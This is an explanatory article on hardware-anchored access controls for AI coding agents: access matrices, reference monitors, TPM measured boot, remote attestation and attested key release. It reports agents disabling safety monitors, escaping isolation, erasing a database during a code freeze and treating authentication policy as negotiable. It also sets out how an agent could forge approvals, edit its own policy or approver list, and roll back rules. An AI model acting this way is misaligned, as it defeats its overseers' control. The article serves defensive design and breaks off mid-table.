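# Anchoring an AI agent's access controls and approvals in hardware

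## What the agent must not be able to change

An AI agent is a model together with the software that lets it run tools and act on other systems. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, runs commands and submits changes to a codebase. A policy is a set of machine-readable rules that limit what the agent may do, and a policy enforcer checks each request against those rules and allows or refuses it. Some rules require an approval sequence, the ordered steps that people or devices must complete before an action takes effect. Hardware anchoring means moving the critical parts of these controls into devices that the agent's software cannot rewrite, such as security chips, approval devices with their own button or screen, and separate processors.

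This protection is needed because of where agents' policies are usually stored. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern, and has one of three behaviours: "allow" runs a matching call without asking, "ask" always prompts, and "deny" refuses. Deny rules override allow rules. An administrator controls one tier of rules, but others are stored as plain text in the user's settings file and in settings files inside the project directory. A program that can write to those files can change the rules they contain unless something else prevents it.

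In 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI got past the controls that isolated them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Later that year, two of the company's agents disabled or removed safety monitoring during ordinary coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Models can behave this way without malice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which draws on the company's internal use of a long-running model, explains that persistence helps such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions.

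### A small access matrix

Suppose a coding agent has read access to a repository and asks for write access. The owner may grant or refuse the request, but the agent must not be able to give itself that access.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, drew such arrangements as an access matrix, a device he took from Graham and Denning. Each row is a subject (a user or program that acts), each column is an object (something a subject acts on), and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. For the running example the matrix looks like this:

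| | Repository | Policy file | Approver list | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | none | none | none |
| Human owner | read, write | read, write | read, write | read |
| Policy enforcer | none | read | read | append |

The policy file allows the agent to read the repository, but to write to it only after someone on the approver list has agreed. The policy enforcer checks the policy file and the approver list at each request and adds a line to the log.

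Changing a single cell to give the agent write permission on the policy file lets it add a rule that allows it to write to the repository. The enforcer, working as designed, finds the rule at the next request and allows the write. The agent can add similar rules to give itself access to the approver list and the log. Write permission on the policy file therefore lets the agent obtain every permission that the policy governs.

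An agent that can edit the approver list can also give itself access. It adds an account that it controls, submits a request, and approves the request from that account. The log then shows a properly approved request. Write permission on the log itself gives the agent no new access, but it lets the agent remove the evidence. For this reason, the enforcer can only append to the log, and even the owner can only read it.

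A seemingly harmless permission can also include the dangerous one. If the policy file sits in the repository, as project settings often do, an owner who grants the agent's original request also gives it control of the policy. The agent described by the row can also change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that installs plugins or edits its own system prompt may, by its next call, have materially different capabilities than when it was authorized. For example, a coding agent that installs a package can then do whatever the package can do.

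### Whether a right can leak

A reader can check this matrix by eye, but real ones change constantly as people create files, share them and add accounts. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could determine, from a matrix and the commands that change it, whether a given right will ever appear where it was absent.

In this model, a command first checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed list of primitive operations, which are of six kinds: enter a right, delete a right, create a subject, destroy a subject, create an object, or destroy an object. One sample command lets a file's owner give anyone the right to read it. A command *leaks* a right if it can enter that right into a cell that did not contain it, and a starting matrix is *unsafe* for the right if some sequence of commands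 ends in a leak. Leaks are often intended, as when an owner shares a file, so a useful safety test first removes the subjects trusted with the right and then checks whether the others can cause a leak.

If every command performs only one primitive operation, an algorithm exists. The shortest sequence that leads up to a leak then has at most

g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

commands, where g is the number of kinds of right, |S| the number of subjects and |O| the number of objects, with subjects counted among the objects. The running example has three kinds of right (read, write, append), three subjects and seven objects, so the bound is 3 × 4 × 8 + 1 = 97. But the restriction is severe. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations, and Harrison and colleagues considered the case too limited to model interesting systems.

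Without the restriction, no algorithm gives the right answer for every system. The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, out of access rights. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the next one. The symbol in the cell and the machine's current state become rights that a subject holds over itself, and each move becomes a command. The right that represents the final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever will. If commands cannot create new subjects or objects, the question becomes decidable again, but it is complete for polynomial space, so the time to answer it probably grows exponentially.

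This result does not rule out securing a system, but Harrison and colleagues concluded that designers have to work with restricted systems, or with one system at a time. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a particular system in which the answer takes time proportional to the system's size.

If the owner is trusted, the owner's row can be removed from the matrix, which leaves the agent and the policy enforcer. If neither can run a command that enters a right over the repository, the policy file, the approver list or the log, then no sequence of commands can leak such a right, and no further analysis is needed. Once the agent has even one such command, somebody has to work out everything that the command could lead to. This is the practical argument for denying the agent any right to change rules, instead of granting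 it a limited one.

It looks safe to relax this restriction by letting an agent add rules during its work, provided that they only tighten the rules loaded before it started. The policy enforcer that Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built in *ActPlane* allows this. It fits the 1976 model, in which commands check only whether rights are present, so removing a right cannot unlock a command. Looser arrangements are easy to get wrong. For example, Fei and colleagues found that a party trusted only to answer Claude Code's permission prompts could use its answers to delete the operator's deny rules.

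### Three requirements for the enforcer

Protecting the rules achieves little if the agent can bypass the component that applies them. Anderson was concerned with what he called the malicious user, someone with legitimate access to a shared computer who writes and runs programs to seize control of it. A coding agent has the same opportunities, whatever its intentions. He proposed the reference monitor, the idea that every attempt by a program to reach another program, data or a device must be checked against a list of authorised kinds of access. The hardware and software that carry out the check must meet three requirements.

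- Every access goes through it. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write a device. Most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so some accesses escaped the check. The operating system itself did not qualify as the reference monitor. With its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against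 it.

Agent software can fail in the same ways. Many policy enforcers inspect the agent's tool calls, the structured requests a model makes for its surrounding software to do something. Zheng and colleagues note that such a check misses a `git commit` (the command that records a change in a repository) inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, because the tool call shows only a request to run the script. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) address tampering. They observe that the controls of an enforcer, which they call a supervisor, are only as strong as its isolation from the agent. An agent that takes over an enforcer on the same machine can bypass the policy and alter the log.

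The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. An ordinary operating system adds a great deal of code to it. Dedicated hardware is appealing largely because it can leave that code out.

The reference monitor also rests on assumptions that Anderson listed. The system must know for certain who each user is, physical security must be adequate, communications between users and the system must be protected, and the hardware must work properly. In 1972, guards and locked rooms could provide much of this. An agent that runs unattended on a developer's laptop or a rented server lacks those protections. The first assumption is especially hard to meet, because the enforcer has to know that an approval came from the owner.

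### Why a dialog on the agent's machine fails

Software commonly asks for approval through a dialog box. When the agent requests write access, its software composes a description of the request, and the operating system displays it in a window. The owner clicks "Allow". The operating system passes the click to the agent's software as an event, the software records that the owner agreed, and the enforcer lets the change through.

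All of this happens in software on the machine where the agent works. The dialog works as long as the agent is confined to its own process and cannot access the window or the stored result. Once the agent controls the machine, it can show the owner "run the tests" while the actual request is for write access, generate the click itself, or skip the window and record the agreement directly. The enforcer receives the same message in every case, so it cannot tell a real approval from a forged one.

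Written instructions to the agent are weaker still. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, describes an agent on the programming platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, although its user had repeatedly declared a code freeze. The freeze existed only as words in a conversation, and the agent's credentials still worked on the live database.

### Hashes, signatures and nonces

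The enforcer needs evidence that the agent's machine cannot manufacture. Three cryptographic tools supply most of it.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file or message. Changing one character of the input changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. If the owner approves the hash of a request to write to one branch of the repository, that approval is not valid for a request to write to every branch.

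A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key signed exactly that message.

A nonce is a number that a system accepts only once. It prevents replay, in which the agent submits a genuine approval again.

The approval record in UT Austin's lecture contains the hash of the exact action, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry time fifteen minutes later, and a random 16-byte nonce. Just before acting, the program checks that the record has not expired, that the action about to run still has the approved hash, that the nonce has not been used before, and that the circumstances the approver saw have not changed.

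An agent that controls the machine could still write such a record itself, with a fresh nonce and the owner's name on it. A signature prevents this if the enforcer runs somewhere safe and accepts only records signed with the owner's private key. But if that key is a file on the laptop, the agent can copy it and sign any record it writes.

### The kinds of hardware

The enforcer verifies a signature with a public key, but something else must establish that the key belongs to the owner and that the enforcer is running the right code. This chain of checks ends at the root of trust, a component that we have to assume behaves correctly. Every other check depends on that assumption. A chip is a better candidate for the root of trust than a file because the agent's software cannot rewrite it. The devices that can serve as a root of trust, or extend one, differ considerably.

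- A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Bank cards contain one.
- A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standard security chip in personal computers and servers. It records what software the machine loaded and can refuse to use a key if the record is wrong.
- A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant appliance or card that holds the keys of a whole organisation.
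- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory is out of reach of the operating system and of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A confidential VM is an entire virtual machine inside a TEE, and Abdollahi and colleagues place the agent in one and its enforcer in another.
- A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. Nvidia's Sentry enforces access policies from one, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*.
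- An approval device has a button, a screen or both. A touch on the button establishes user presence: somebody was there, though the touch does not show who, or what they understood. A PIN or fingerprint adds user verification, a local check that the person is the device's enrolled user. A trusted display is a screen that the device itself drives, so that the agent's machine cannot alter what it shows.

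Several of these devices can also report on software. A measurement is a hash of a program or configuration that the hardware records when the program loads. An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of these measurements that a remote party can check. That party supplies a nonce so that nobody can pass off an old statement as current. An attestation identifies what loaded, but Abdollahi and colleagues caution that it does not prove that an agent is honest or that the software has stayed uncompromised since.

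### Three levels of adversary

Whether these protections work depends on what the adversary controls. Here, "adversary" includes an agent that misbehaves by mistake and a person who has hijacked an agent.

| Adversary | What it controls | What it can do in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Its own process, with the files and tools open to it | Run scripts, write any file its account can write, send the enforcer misleading requests |
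| Host-controlling | The operating system or the hypervisor | Forge dialogs and clicks, copy keys from disk or ordinary memory, replace an enforcer that runs on the same machine |
| Physical | The hardware itself | Open a device, probe a chip, tap the wires between components |

An agent normally starts as a software-only adversary and becomes a host-controlling one by exploiting a bug or a careless configuration. Physical attacks require someone to handle the hardware, so the physical adversary is in practice a person, such as a thief or a data-centre technician.

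Designs differ in how powerful an adversary they assume. *ActPlane* enforces its rules inside the operating system's kernel, and Zheng and colleagues put compromise of the kernel out of scope, so it resists only a software-only adversary. *Airlock* assumes a much stronger adversary, where the agent controls the kernel of its own virtual machine and the host beneath may be malicious and colluding with it. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks. They also exclude denial of service, since a hostile host can always delay or stop the agent's work. This second exclusion matters less here than it might seem, because stopping the machine gives the agent no permissions.

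### Keys, approvals, rules and enforcement

A designer has four things to protect, whichever level they aim for, and a failure in any one of them can give the agent write access.

The keys come first because the other protections rely on signatures. Keeping the keys secret is not enough, because the agent can use the owner's private key without seeing it if the secure element that stores the key signs whatever the laptop sends.

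Approvals must come from the right person and apply to the current request. Even a valid signature can do harm if the owner misread the request or the enforcer accepts last month's approval for today's action.

The rules include both the policy file and the approver list. The agent must not be able to restore an older version of either that the owner once signed (known as rollback), because it would regain permissions that the owner has since withdrawn.

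Enforcement works only if the policy enforcer runs the intended code and every path to the repository passes through it. If someone has left a second credential with write access in a configuration file, the agent can use it to write to the repository without going through the enforcer.

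## How hardware proves which software and policy are running

Before the policy enforcer receives a credential with write access to the repository, someone has to check that it is running the intended code and policy. The evidence has to come from a component that recorded the enforcer's software before that software could interfere, because a modified enforcer can send the same answer about itself as the original.

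### Measured boot

On an ordinary PC or server, a TPM keeps this record, but the chip does not itself examine software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, Internet Engineering Task Force, RFC 9334, 2023) notes that another component has to supply the TPM with values. The TPM stores whatever values it receives, true or false, so the record's accuracy depends on which code supplies them and when.

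Measured boot begins at power-on, when the processor runs code from a fixed location, ideally in read-only memory that malicious software cannot modify. This code hashes the next stage, usually a bootloader, and sends the hash to the TPM before starting it. The bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. The kernel can then send the TPM a hash of an application such as the policy enforcer, and the enforcer can send a hash of its policy file.

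A modified bootloader could record a false hash for the kernel. But its own hash is recorded in the TPM before it runs, and it cannot remove that hash. Anyone who finds an unknown bootloader in the record knows to distrust everything recorded after it.

The first code to run is a root of trust because nothing measures it. According to the standard for the chip, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), nobody can detect misbehaviour in a root of trust, so buyers rely on certificates from the manufacturer or an evaluator as assurance that it was built properly. Until recently, they had to trust the TPM's own firmware in the same way. The Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) announced a way to check cryptographically which firmware version the chip is running.

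### A three-stage example

The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only *extend* the register, which means that the TPM joins the old value to the new measurement and stores the hash of the two:

new = H(old || measurement)

Suppose the startup code measures the operating system, the operating system measures the enforcer, and the enforcer measures its policy. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash that squares its input and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Each measurement has two digits, and the register starts at 00. The agent then changes one line of the policy file, from "writes need the owner's approval" to "writes are allowed", and restarts the machine.

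| What is measured | Original measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement after the edit | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 12 | 0012² mod 97 = 47 | 12 | 47 |
| Policy enforcer | 35 | 4735² mod 97 = 33 | 35 | 33 |
| Policy file | 58 | 3358² mod 97 = 11 | 59 | 3359² mod 97 = 35 |

The register now holds 35 instead of 11. Extending it again with the original policy's measurement does not restore 11, because 3558² mod 97 is 88. To get back to 11, the agent needs a number x for which H(35 || x) = 11. With the toy hash, it can try all hundred possibilities and find that 52 works. With SHA-256, a hash in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find a suitable value among the 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

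A reset returns the register to its starting value, but it also stops the agent and gives control of the processor back to the first code, which starts measuring again. If the edited policy is still on the disk, the register ends at 35 once more.

According to an explanation on Stack Exchange, a TPM command can reset some PCRs without a restart, so the policy has to go into one of the others. Some processors can also begin a new chain without a reboot. The processor then acts as the first code and protects the memory it measures.

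The final value shows that something changed, but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements, which can be stored in ordinary memory. Anyone checking the log repeats the calculation and compares the result with the register. If the agent changes the last entry from 59 back to 58, the calculation gives 11, while the register holds 35.

Measured boot does not detect changes made to a file after it is measured, which matters particularly for policies. If the agent edits the policy file after the enforcer has measured it, the register stays at 11. An enforcer that rereads the file at each request, as the one in the running example does, would then apply unmeasured rules. To prevent this, the enforcer must either use the copy it measured or extend the register whenever it loads a new one.

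### Secure boot and measured boot

Measured boot lets an altered policy load. The Trusted Computing Group's stated philosophy is that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately. Secure boot, by contrast, blocks code that fails a check.

The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the form of secure boot found on most PCs. The firmware holds one list of trusted certificates and hashes and another of revoked ones. Before a boot program runs, the firmware checks it against the revoked list, then the trusted list, and blocks it if it is revoked or unknown. Two further levels of keys control who can change the lists. Some machines skip these checks for frequently used or unchanged programs to start faster.

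Secure boot would stop the agent from installing an unsigned bootloader, but it would not normally detect the edited policy, because the policy is a data file. It also accepts an old, validly signed program with a known flaw until someone revokes that program. The BlackLotus malware exploited such a flaw in a Windows bootloader. Affected machines showed Secure Boot as active and enforcing even though it had lost access to its lists partway through startup. Revocation was slow because many devices did not have enough space for revoked entries to store the hashes of all the vulnerable bootloaders.

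The local status display was wrong in that case, and secure boot cannot by itself prove its state to an outsider. A TPM can supply the proof, because the firmware records the Secure Boot configuration in PCR 7. Secure boot and measured boot are otherwise independent, and the NSA warns administrators not to assume that Secure Boot is on just because TPM attestation works. In the running example, an owner would want secure boot to keep out unauthorised startup code and measured boot to show which enforcer and policy loaded.

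### Remote attestation

The record becomes useful when another machine can check it. RFC 9334 names the parties involved, which correspond to the running example as follows.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The machine running the policy enforcer |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | A checking service outside the agent's reach |
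| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The service holding the write credential |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The enforcer's developer and, for the policy, the owner |
| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for checking | The owner or an administrator |

With a TPM, an attestation goes through these steps.

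1. The verifier sends an unpredictable nonce.
2. The TPM puts the nonce and the requested register values into a report, called a quote, and signs it with an attestation key that never leaves the chip in usable form.
3. The machine returns the quote with its measurement log and certificates.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer.
5. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares the measurements with the expected ones.
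6. It sends the result to the relying party, which releases the credential or withholds it.

An attacker could target the second step by writing a false quote and asking the TPM to sign it as ordinary data. To prevent this, the TPM starts every message it generates about itself with a special header and refuses to approve outside data for signing if it starts with the same header. The attestation key signs only hashes that the TPM has computed, so an attacker can't avoid this check by hashing the false quote elsewhere. An agent that controls the operating system can request any number of quotes, but each one will contain the true register values.

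The certificates in the fourth step have to identify the machine as well as authenticate the chip. An endorsement certificate shows that the TPM is genuine. A platform certificate shows that this TPM is attached to a particular machine and to the code that makes its first measurements. A certification authority can rely on both when it certifies the attestation key. If the verifier accepted any genuine TPM, the agent could forward the nonce to an untouched computer and return that computer's quote. A verifier may also need to reject a healthy machine because it is the wrong one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

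The nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote after the verifier sent the request. It does not show when the software was measured, so a server that last restarted in March will still return measurements from March in a newly signed quote. A clock can replace the nonce, but many TEEs have no trustworthy clock.

The verifier's list of expected values needs protection too. If the agent can add the hash of its edited policy to that list, attestation succeeds and the credential goes to an enforcer that allows all writes.

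### What a TEE measures

A TPM's record covers the machine from its firmware upwards. The NSA's *UEFI Defensive Practices Guidance* (2017) shows how this record is divided among the TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs) during startup. PCR 2 covers firmware from add-in cards, PCR 3 covers that firmware's configuration, PCR 4 covers the chosen boot device, and PCRs 8 to 15 hold values from the operating system. To establish the state of the whole machine, a verifier needs expected values for the entire record.

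When the host creates a TEE, the processor or its security firmware hashes the code and data placed there at the start. This measurement excludes the host's operating system because the hardware keeps it out of the TEE's memory, so the verifier has far less software to check. An agent that takes over the host can still stop the enforcer or withhold data from it, but cannot rewrite it.

How much the measurement covers depends on the design. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) explain in *Who Governs the Machine?* that Intel, AMD and Arm now offer TEEs that hold an entire virtual machine. The initial measurement of such a machine may include only its firmware, so the software inside then has to continue the chain stage by stage, much as with a TPM. In every design, the initial measurement leaves out files that arrive after launch, so if the enforcer downloads its policy, something has to measure that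 policy separately.

### Releasing a credential only to the right enforcer

An attestation has no effect unless something of value depends on it, in this case the credential with write access to the repository. If a service outside the agent's reach releases the credential only after receiving the correct measurements, an altered enforcer cannot write to the repository.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers this through two products. Nitro Enclaves are isolated environments that run beside an ordinary rented server, called the parent instance. The Key Management Service (KMS) holds encryption keys and uses each key only for callers that the key's policy permits. The owner encrypts the repository credential with a KMS key, puts the enforcer in an enclave, and leaves the agent outside.

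AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* documents the conditions that tie a key to an enclave's measurements. Adapted to the running example, a statement in the key's policy could look like this:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/policy-enforcer" },
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "(hash of the enforcer's image)",
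      "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR16": "(register value for the policy)"
    }
  }
}
```

The statement allows only one role, a kind of AWS account identity, to decrypt, and only if both measurements match. `ImageSha384` is the hash of the enclave's image, which contains the enforcer's code. `PCR16` is a custom register that the enforcer extends with the hash of its policy when it starts.

The policy condition is useful only together with the image condition, because a different program could extend the register with the hash of the approved policy and then ignore the policy. The image condition establishes that the program that measures the policy is the real enforcer. An owner could instead build the policy into the image and use the image hash alone, but would then have to build a new image for every policy change.

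At startup, the enforcer obtains a signed attestation document containing its measurements and a public key that it has just generated. It sends this document to KMS with the encrypted credential. KMS checks the signature, compares the measurements with the condition, and encrypts its response with the enclave's public key. This encryption is necessary because the enclave has no network connection of its own, so the response travels through the parent instance, where the agent may be listening.

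If the agent has changed even one line of the policy, the value in PCR 16 is different and KMS rejects the request. KMS also rejects calls the agent makes itself using the same role, because the agent has no attestation document. The agent could copy a genuine document from the enforcer's traffic, but only the enforcer can decrypt the response.

For ordinary servers, AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* describes a similar condition that compares the registers of a virtual TPM. The relying party could also be a blockchain contract instead of a key service. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a contract that pays out on an agent's request only if the request comes with an attestation of approved code, but it analyzes the contract's security only qualitatively.

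The arrangement on AWS can fail even if the enclave has no flaw. A key policy may contain several statements, any of which can grant access, so a single statement that omits the attestation condition can expose the key. Prowler's *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, the documentation for a tool that checks for this mistake, warns that without the condition, any identity with decryption permission can use the key, including a compromised parent instance. An agent whose account can edit the key policy can also delete the condition and so remove its own restriction.

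KMS checks the measurements only when it decrypts. Once the enforcer has the credential, changing the condition does not revoke it, so the credential should expire quickly enough to force a new check. The owner also has to trust AWS a great deal, because AWS supplies and vouches for the hardware, checks the evidence, and holds the key. An independent verifier would divide that trust, but the owner would have to find or run one.

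### What a matching measurement leaves open

Even if the hardware's signing key has stayed secret and every value matches, attestation shows only what loaded. Suppose the enforcer has a bug in the code that reads the agent's requests, and the agent sends a request that exploits the bug to take control of the enforcer. This changes the enforcer's memory but not the registers, so a new attestation an hour later will still match. Frequent attestation catches a machine that has restarted with different software, but not this kind of attack. Restarting the enforcer removes the intruder from memory, but the bug remains.

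A hash also can't show whether a policy is sensible. If the owner mistakenly approves a rule that lets the agent write to every branch, the hardware will confirm that this rule is in force. Attestation is therefore only as useful as the review done before the policy's hash was recorded as the expected value.

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that when code is fixed and runs deterministically, knowing the code is effectively knowing the behaviour. This is roughly right for a small policy enforcer that people have analysed, but too strong for software with exploitable bugs. An AI agent's actions, by contrast, depend on a model's reasoning about whatever it reads, so the same measured software may run the tests today and delete them tomorrow. They call assurance about such behaviour an open research problem. In the running example, attesting the enforcer is therefore much more valuable than attesting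 the agent.

### Attesting what an agent can do

Other services may still want information about the agent before they accept its requests. Kurtz and Krawiecka argued in April 2026 that proof of the agent's code and hardware is not enough for this. They want *capability attestation*, which would also cover the tools an agent can call, the classes of data it can access and the constraints on its behaviour.

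In one version, the owner would issue the coding agent a signed credential stating that it may read the repository but may write to it only after approval. Another service could verify the signature before acting on the agent's request. The credential would show what the owner authorised, but not which tools the agent actually has.

Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest measuring the agent's tools as well, an idea they label speculative. The agent would start with a fixed set of functions and plugins, and the TEE would include them in its initial measurement, along with the software that runs the agent and the model's weights. A single report would then show that the listed tools are unaltered and that the agent has no others in that session.

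This would need several things that are not in place. The tool set would have to stay fixed for the whole session, which rules out agents that install plugins as they work. Some authority would have to examine and sign each tool, and the signature would be only as reliable as the examination. Somebody would have to govern the registry of approved tools. A relying service would also need a way to judge combinations of tools, since an agent could leak data by combining tools that are each harmless. Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a separate risk score for this, and say that whether the scheme can work across a large organisation remains to be tested.

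Coding agents are a particularly hard case because they usually have a command line. A report can accurately list the command line among the measured tools, but the agent can use it to write and run programs that the report doesn't list. Tools that call remote services pose a similar problem because the measurement covers the local program that makes the call but not the remote service. The proposal therefore suits agents with a few narrow functions better than the agent in the running example.

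An agent should not decide whether to check an attestation. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed that only one of them would authenticate the other, which violated their stated policy. The experimenters attributed this to the language models treating the policy as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that deterministic software outside the model has to carry out the check.

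## How a chip lets a key be used only after set conditions are met

Attestation controls which enforcer receives a credential, but the credential then sits in the enforcer's memory, where an attacker who exploits a bug can copy it. It is safer to keep a private key inside a chip that never hands it over and uses it only when certain conditions are met.

Suppose the repository's server gives the coding agent write access only when it receives a grant signed with one key, the write key. The grant names the agent, the branch and an expiry time. The agent may request a grant, but it must not be able to get one signed on its own.

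### Keys that software can use but not read

Secure elements, TPMs and HSMs can all generate a key pair internally and give out only the public key. Software refers to the private key by a handle, a short reference number. It sends the device a hash and gets back a signature.

A TPM's private key is readable only inside the chip, in what the Trusted Computing Group calls a shielded location. The machine may store the key on disk, but the TPM first encrypts it and adds a check value that exposes any alteration. An agent that copies the file cannot use it on another computer. TPMs also have a command for moving keys between chips, so the owner has to block such transfers when creating the write key.

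Anyone who copies an ordinary key file can sign anything with it, on any machine, until everyone stops accepting the key. If the key cannot leave the device, an agent can misuse the key only while it has access to the device. Signatures the agent has already obtained remain valid, however, so it could stockpile signed grants. The server can prevent this by requiring every grant to contain a nonce the server has just issued.

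### Signing on request

An agent that can have the chip sign anything can give itself write access without a copy of the key. It writes a grant for that access, sends the grant's hash to the chip, and receives a valid signature. The chip gets only the hash, so it cannot check what the grant allows.

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing*, a 2026 student project at Aalto University, Sambrook considers how an agent that reads emails, contracts and web pages could ask for a signature on something the user never authorised. One of these texts may contain hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for part of its task.

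Sambrook's design puts a server between the agent and the device that holds the key. The agent sends its requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. The server checks the agent's identity, permissions and quota. It also checks whether the content to be signed matches an earlier commitment and whether untrusted material has influenced the request. Another component compares ambiguous requests with the user's intent. Only requests that pass these checks reach the key, through PKCS#11, a standard interface that works with many kinds of device.

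Sambrook claims that this design eliminates key theft, which is reasonable if the device has no flaw. Misuse of the key is harder to rule out, because the server that decides what to sign is software. If the agent takes over the server or finds another route to the device, it can get anything signed. The comparison with the user's intent also requires judgement, so it can be wrong in a way that a signature check cannot.

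The chip maker Goodix (2026) announced a commercial secure element for AI agents in devices such as smart speakers and in-car assistants. According to the company, the secure element stores API keys, the secret strings that software uses to identify itself to an online service, and runs the encrypted connection to that service. The device's main processor supplies the name of an AI model and the content of a request. The secure element then adds the right API key, which never appears outside it.

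These claims come from the vendor, Goodix. It also cites the chip's EAL5+ certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but that covers the chip, not how an agent uses it. Even if every claim is true, an attacker who controls the main processor can write its own requests and have the secure element send them with the owner's API key. Goodix says such an attacker would get only unintelligible encrypted traffic. That may be true of the connection, but each request's content must exist on the main processor before the secure element encrypts it.

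Goodix later added a fingerprint reader, according to Biometric Update's *Goodix adds fingerprint authentication to secure AI agent credentials*. The reader compares the fingerprint inside its own module and sends an encrypted result to the secure element, which then allows the credential to be used. Malicious software would have to wait for an enrolled user to touch the reader, but it could substitute its own request at that moment unless the secure element ties each touch to one request. Biometric Update also reports that researchers bypassed an older Goodix laptop reader in 2023, because enrolment through Linux did not correctly follow the protocol that secures the reader's link to the computer.

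### How a TPM attaches conditions to a key

A TPM can make a key's use depend on conditions that the chip checks itself. The Trusted Computing Group calls a set of such conditions a policy, referred to here as a key policy to distinguish it from the agent's policy. The owner fixes the key policy when creating the key, and the TPM stores the policy as a single hash, called a digest.

To use the key, software opens a policy session, a temporary record inside the TPM that starts with a digest of all zeros. It then runs a series of policy commands, each of which states one condition. When a condition holds, the TPM extends the digest, much as it extends a PCR:

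new = H(old || command code || arguments)

The command code identifies the kind of condition, and the arguments give the details, such as who must approve. Finally, the software sends the TPM a command to sign something with the key. The TPM signs only if the session's digest equals the digest stored with the key.

The TPM can check some conditions only when the software tries to use the key. For example, the PolicyCommandCode command limits a session to one kind of operation. The TPM extends the digest and records the limit immediately, but applies the limit only when the key is used.

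Nobody has to trust the software that runs these commands, because skipping or reordering them produces a different digest. After each successful use, the TPM resets the session and replaces its nonce, so the software must run the whole series again to get a second signature.

The owner can calculate the right digest in advance with a trial session, in which the TPM treats every condition as met. The agent can do the same, but the digest is not a secret, and the TPM does not accept a trial session to authorize the use of a key.

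A key can also have a password, and if the owner leaves the userWithAuth attribute on, anyone with the password can use the key without meeting the policy's conditions. The TPM has no command that directly changes a key's policy after the key is created. The Trusted Computing Group left one out because people who rely on a key could otherwise never know whether a version without the conditions existed.

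### Software state, approver A, approver B

The owner can make the write key require a known software state, then A's approval, then B's. This takes two kinds of command, which the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025) defines.

*PolicyPCR* makes use of the key depend on the software state. The software selects some PCRs, and the TPM hashes their current values and extends the policy digest with the selection and the hash. If a selected PCR changes before the software uses the key, the TPM rejects the session. The TPM detects changes with a counter that rises when almost any PCR changes, so a change to a PCR outside the selection can also force the software to start again.

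*PolicySigned* requires a signed approval. The software supplies the approver's public key and a signature. The TPM verifies the signature and extends the digest with the key's name, a value that identifies the key. The TPM does not add the signature to the digest, so the approver can sign something different each time without changing the resulting digest.

The toy hash from the measured-boot example can show the result. Let the command codes be 1 for PolicyPCR and 2 for PolicySigned, and let the names of A's and B's keys be 24 and 61. The PCR holds 11, the value it has when the machine has loaded the right enforcer and the unedited policy.

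| Command | Calculation | Digest afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | | 00 |
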